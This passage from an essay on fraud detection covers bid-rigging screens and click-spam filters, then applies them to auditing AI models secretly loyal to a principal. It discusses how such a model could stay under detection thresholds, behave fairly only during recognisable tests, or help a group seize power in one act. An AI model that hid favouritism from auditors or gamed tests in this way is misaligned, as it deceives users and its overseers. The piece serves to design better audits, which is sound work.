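Regulators often look for bids that are unusually close together, so a cautious ring might tell its members to keep their bids apart. Ortner and colleagues examined about 400 auctions held from May 2007 to October 2009 in Tsuchiura, a Japanese city where earlier research had found evidence of collusion. These auctions had the gap in near ties described earlier, and few winning bids were close to the maximum price. Both patterns would help a ring evade a screen for close bids.

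This is suggestive evidence at best that cheats adapt. Ortner and colleagues name Brazil, South Korea, Switzerland and the UK as places where authorities use statistical screens, but not Japan. They also don't compare bids from before and after bidders had reason to expect such a screen. They acknowledge that the gap might instead arise because someone coordinates the ring's bids. Mehta and colleagues' results on shadow trading are better evidence, because they show behaviour changing after enforcement.

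If the Tsuchiura bidders were avoiding near ties to evade one screen, they exposed themselves to another, because a shortage of near ties is also a sign of collusion. A regulator who tests for both too many and too few near ties makes it harder for a ring to avoid detection.

### Removing the reason to cheat

ViceROI, which flags publishers that earn an unusually large amount per user, is in principle even harder to evade profitably. A click-spammer can evade it by earning no more per user than an honest publisher, but Dave and colleagues argue that the spammer would then have no reason to risk punishment. They could therefore publish their method without showing fraudsters a profitable way around it.

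ViceROI has to tolerate some variation among honest publishers, and a fraudster can exploit that tolerance. Dave and colleagues simulated click-spammers who mixed their traffic with real visitors from an honest site. ViceROI stopped flagging them when about half of their traffic was real. The researchers see this as an incentive for click-spammers to reform, but a publisher could also stop there and keep the income from the fake half.

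Dave and colleagues also simulated a click-spammer who used more infected computers and had each one click less. Escaping detection took about 100 times as many machines. They say this could reduce profits by up to 99%, though the effect depends on what the machines cost. Suppose a spammer spends $1,000 on machines and earns $200,000. With 100 times as many machines and the same number of clicks, costs rise to $100,000 and profit falls from $199,000 to $100,000, or by about half. If the original machines had cost $3,000, the expanded scheme would lose money.

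The argument carries over to an AI model that earns its principal many small gains. Suppose the cloud supplier's assistant influences 100,000 purchases a year and each extra contract brings $1,000 in profit. An advantage of 2 percentage points is then worth $2 million a year. If auditors can detect anything above half a point, the supplier can gain at most $500,000 a year undetected, which may not justify the cost and risk of planting the loyalty. Auditors would need about four times as many answers to halve that limit.

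This argument fails when one act is enough. A group that wants to seize power may need a model's help only once, and loses nothing if the model treats everyone fairly until then. The comparison with honest business also fails, because the group has no honest way to get what it wants, and if it succeeds it may control the authorities who would punish it. A company that wants one contract worth billions of dollars is in a similar position, though the courts could still punish it. An attacker with political motives may also accept a financial return too low for any fraudster.

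### Secret tests and published ones

Advertising networks keep their filters secret for fear that fraudsters would use the details to avoid them, but Dave and colleagues point out that the TDL4 malware got around such filters anyway. Secrecy about the rules also doesn't help much if testers are predictable. In Edelman's experience, testers of shopping extensions routinely start with a new computer and a new account, and often have no budget for purchases. Honey's checks would have detected all of these habits.

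Publishing a test is less risky if it still works against people who understand it. The firms in Ortner and colleagues' model know which test they face, and the main results hold whether the date of the test is fixed or random. AI auditors don't yet have such a test. A developer could train its model to answer published questions fairly, and an attacker who sees the candidate list can choose a nominee who isn't on it.

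An auditor could make it harder for a model to behave well only during tests by drawing questions at random from real users' requests and sending them from ordinary-looking accounts. A model that treated every possible test fairly would then have to treat most real users fairly too, and its principal would lose most of the benefit of unfair treatment.

Suppose the auditor instead examines a random 1% of real conversations. If the model favours its principal in 200 conversations, the auditor has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of examining at least one of them. If the model does so only once, the chance is 1%. An auditor who examines such a conversation might still not recognise the favouritism. Like the cost-of-evasion argument, random checks work much better against many small favours than against one decisive act.

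A completely secret test creates a different problem, because nobody else can check it. An auditor could make mistakes, leave out a friend's company or choose questions that make a rival look guilty. The accused party could not repeat the test.

The best compromise is probably to publish the method, the baseline and the threshold for a flag in advance, but keep the questions and the candidate list secret until the audit is over. The auditor could also publish a *cryptographic hash* of the secret material beforehand, a short code computed from the text that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a word. Once the auditor released the questions and the list, outsiders could confirm that they were unchanged and repeat the analysis. The next audit would need new questions because these would be public.
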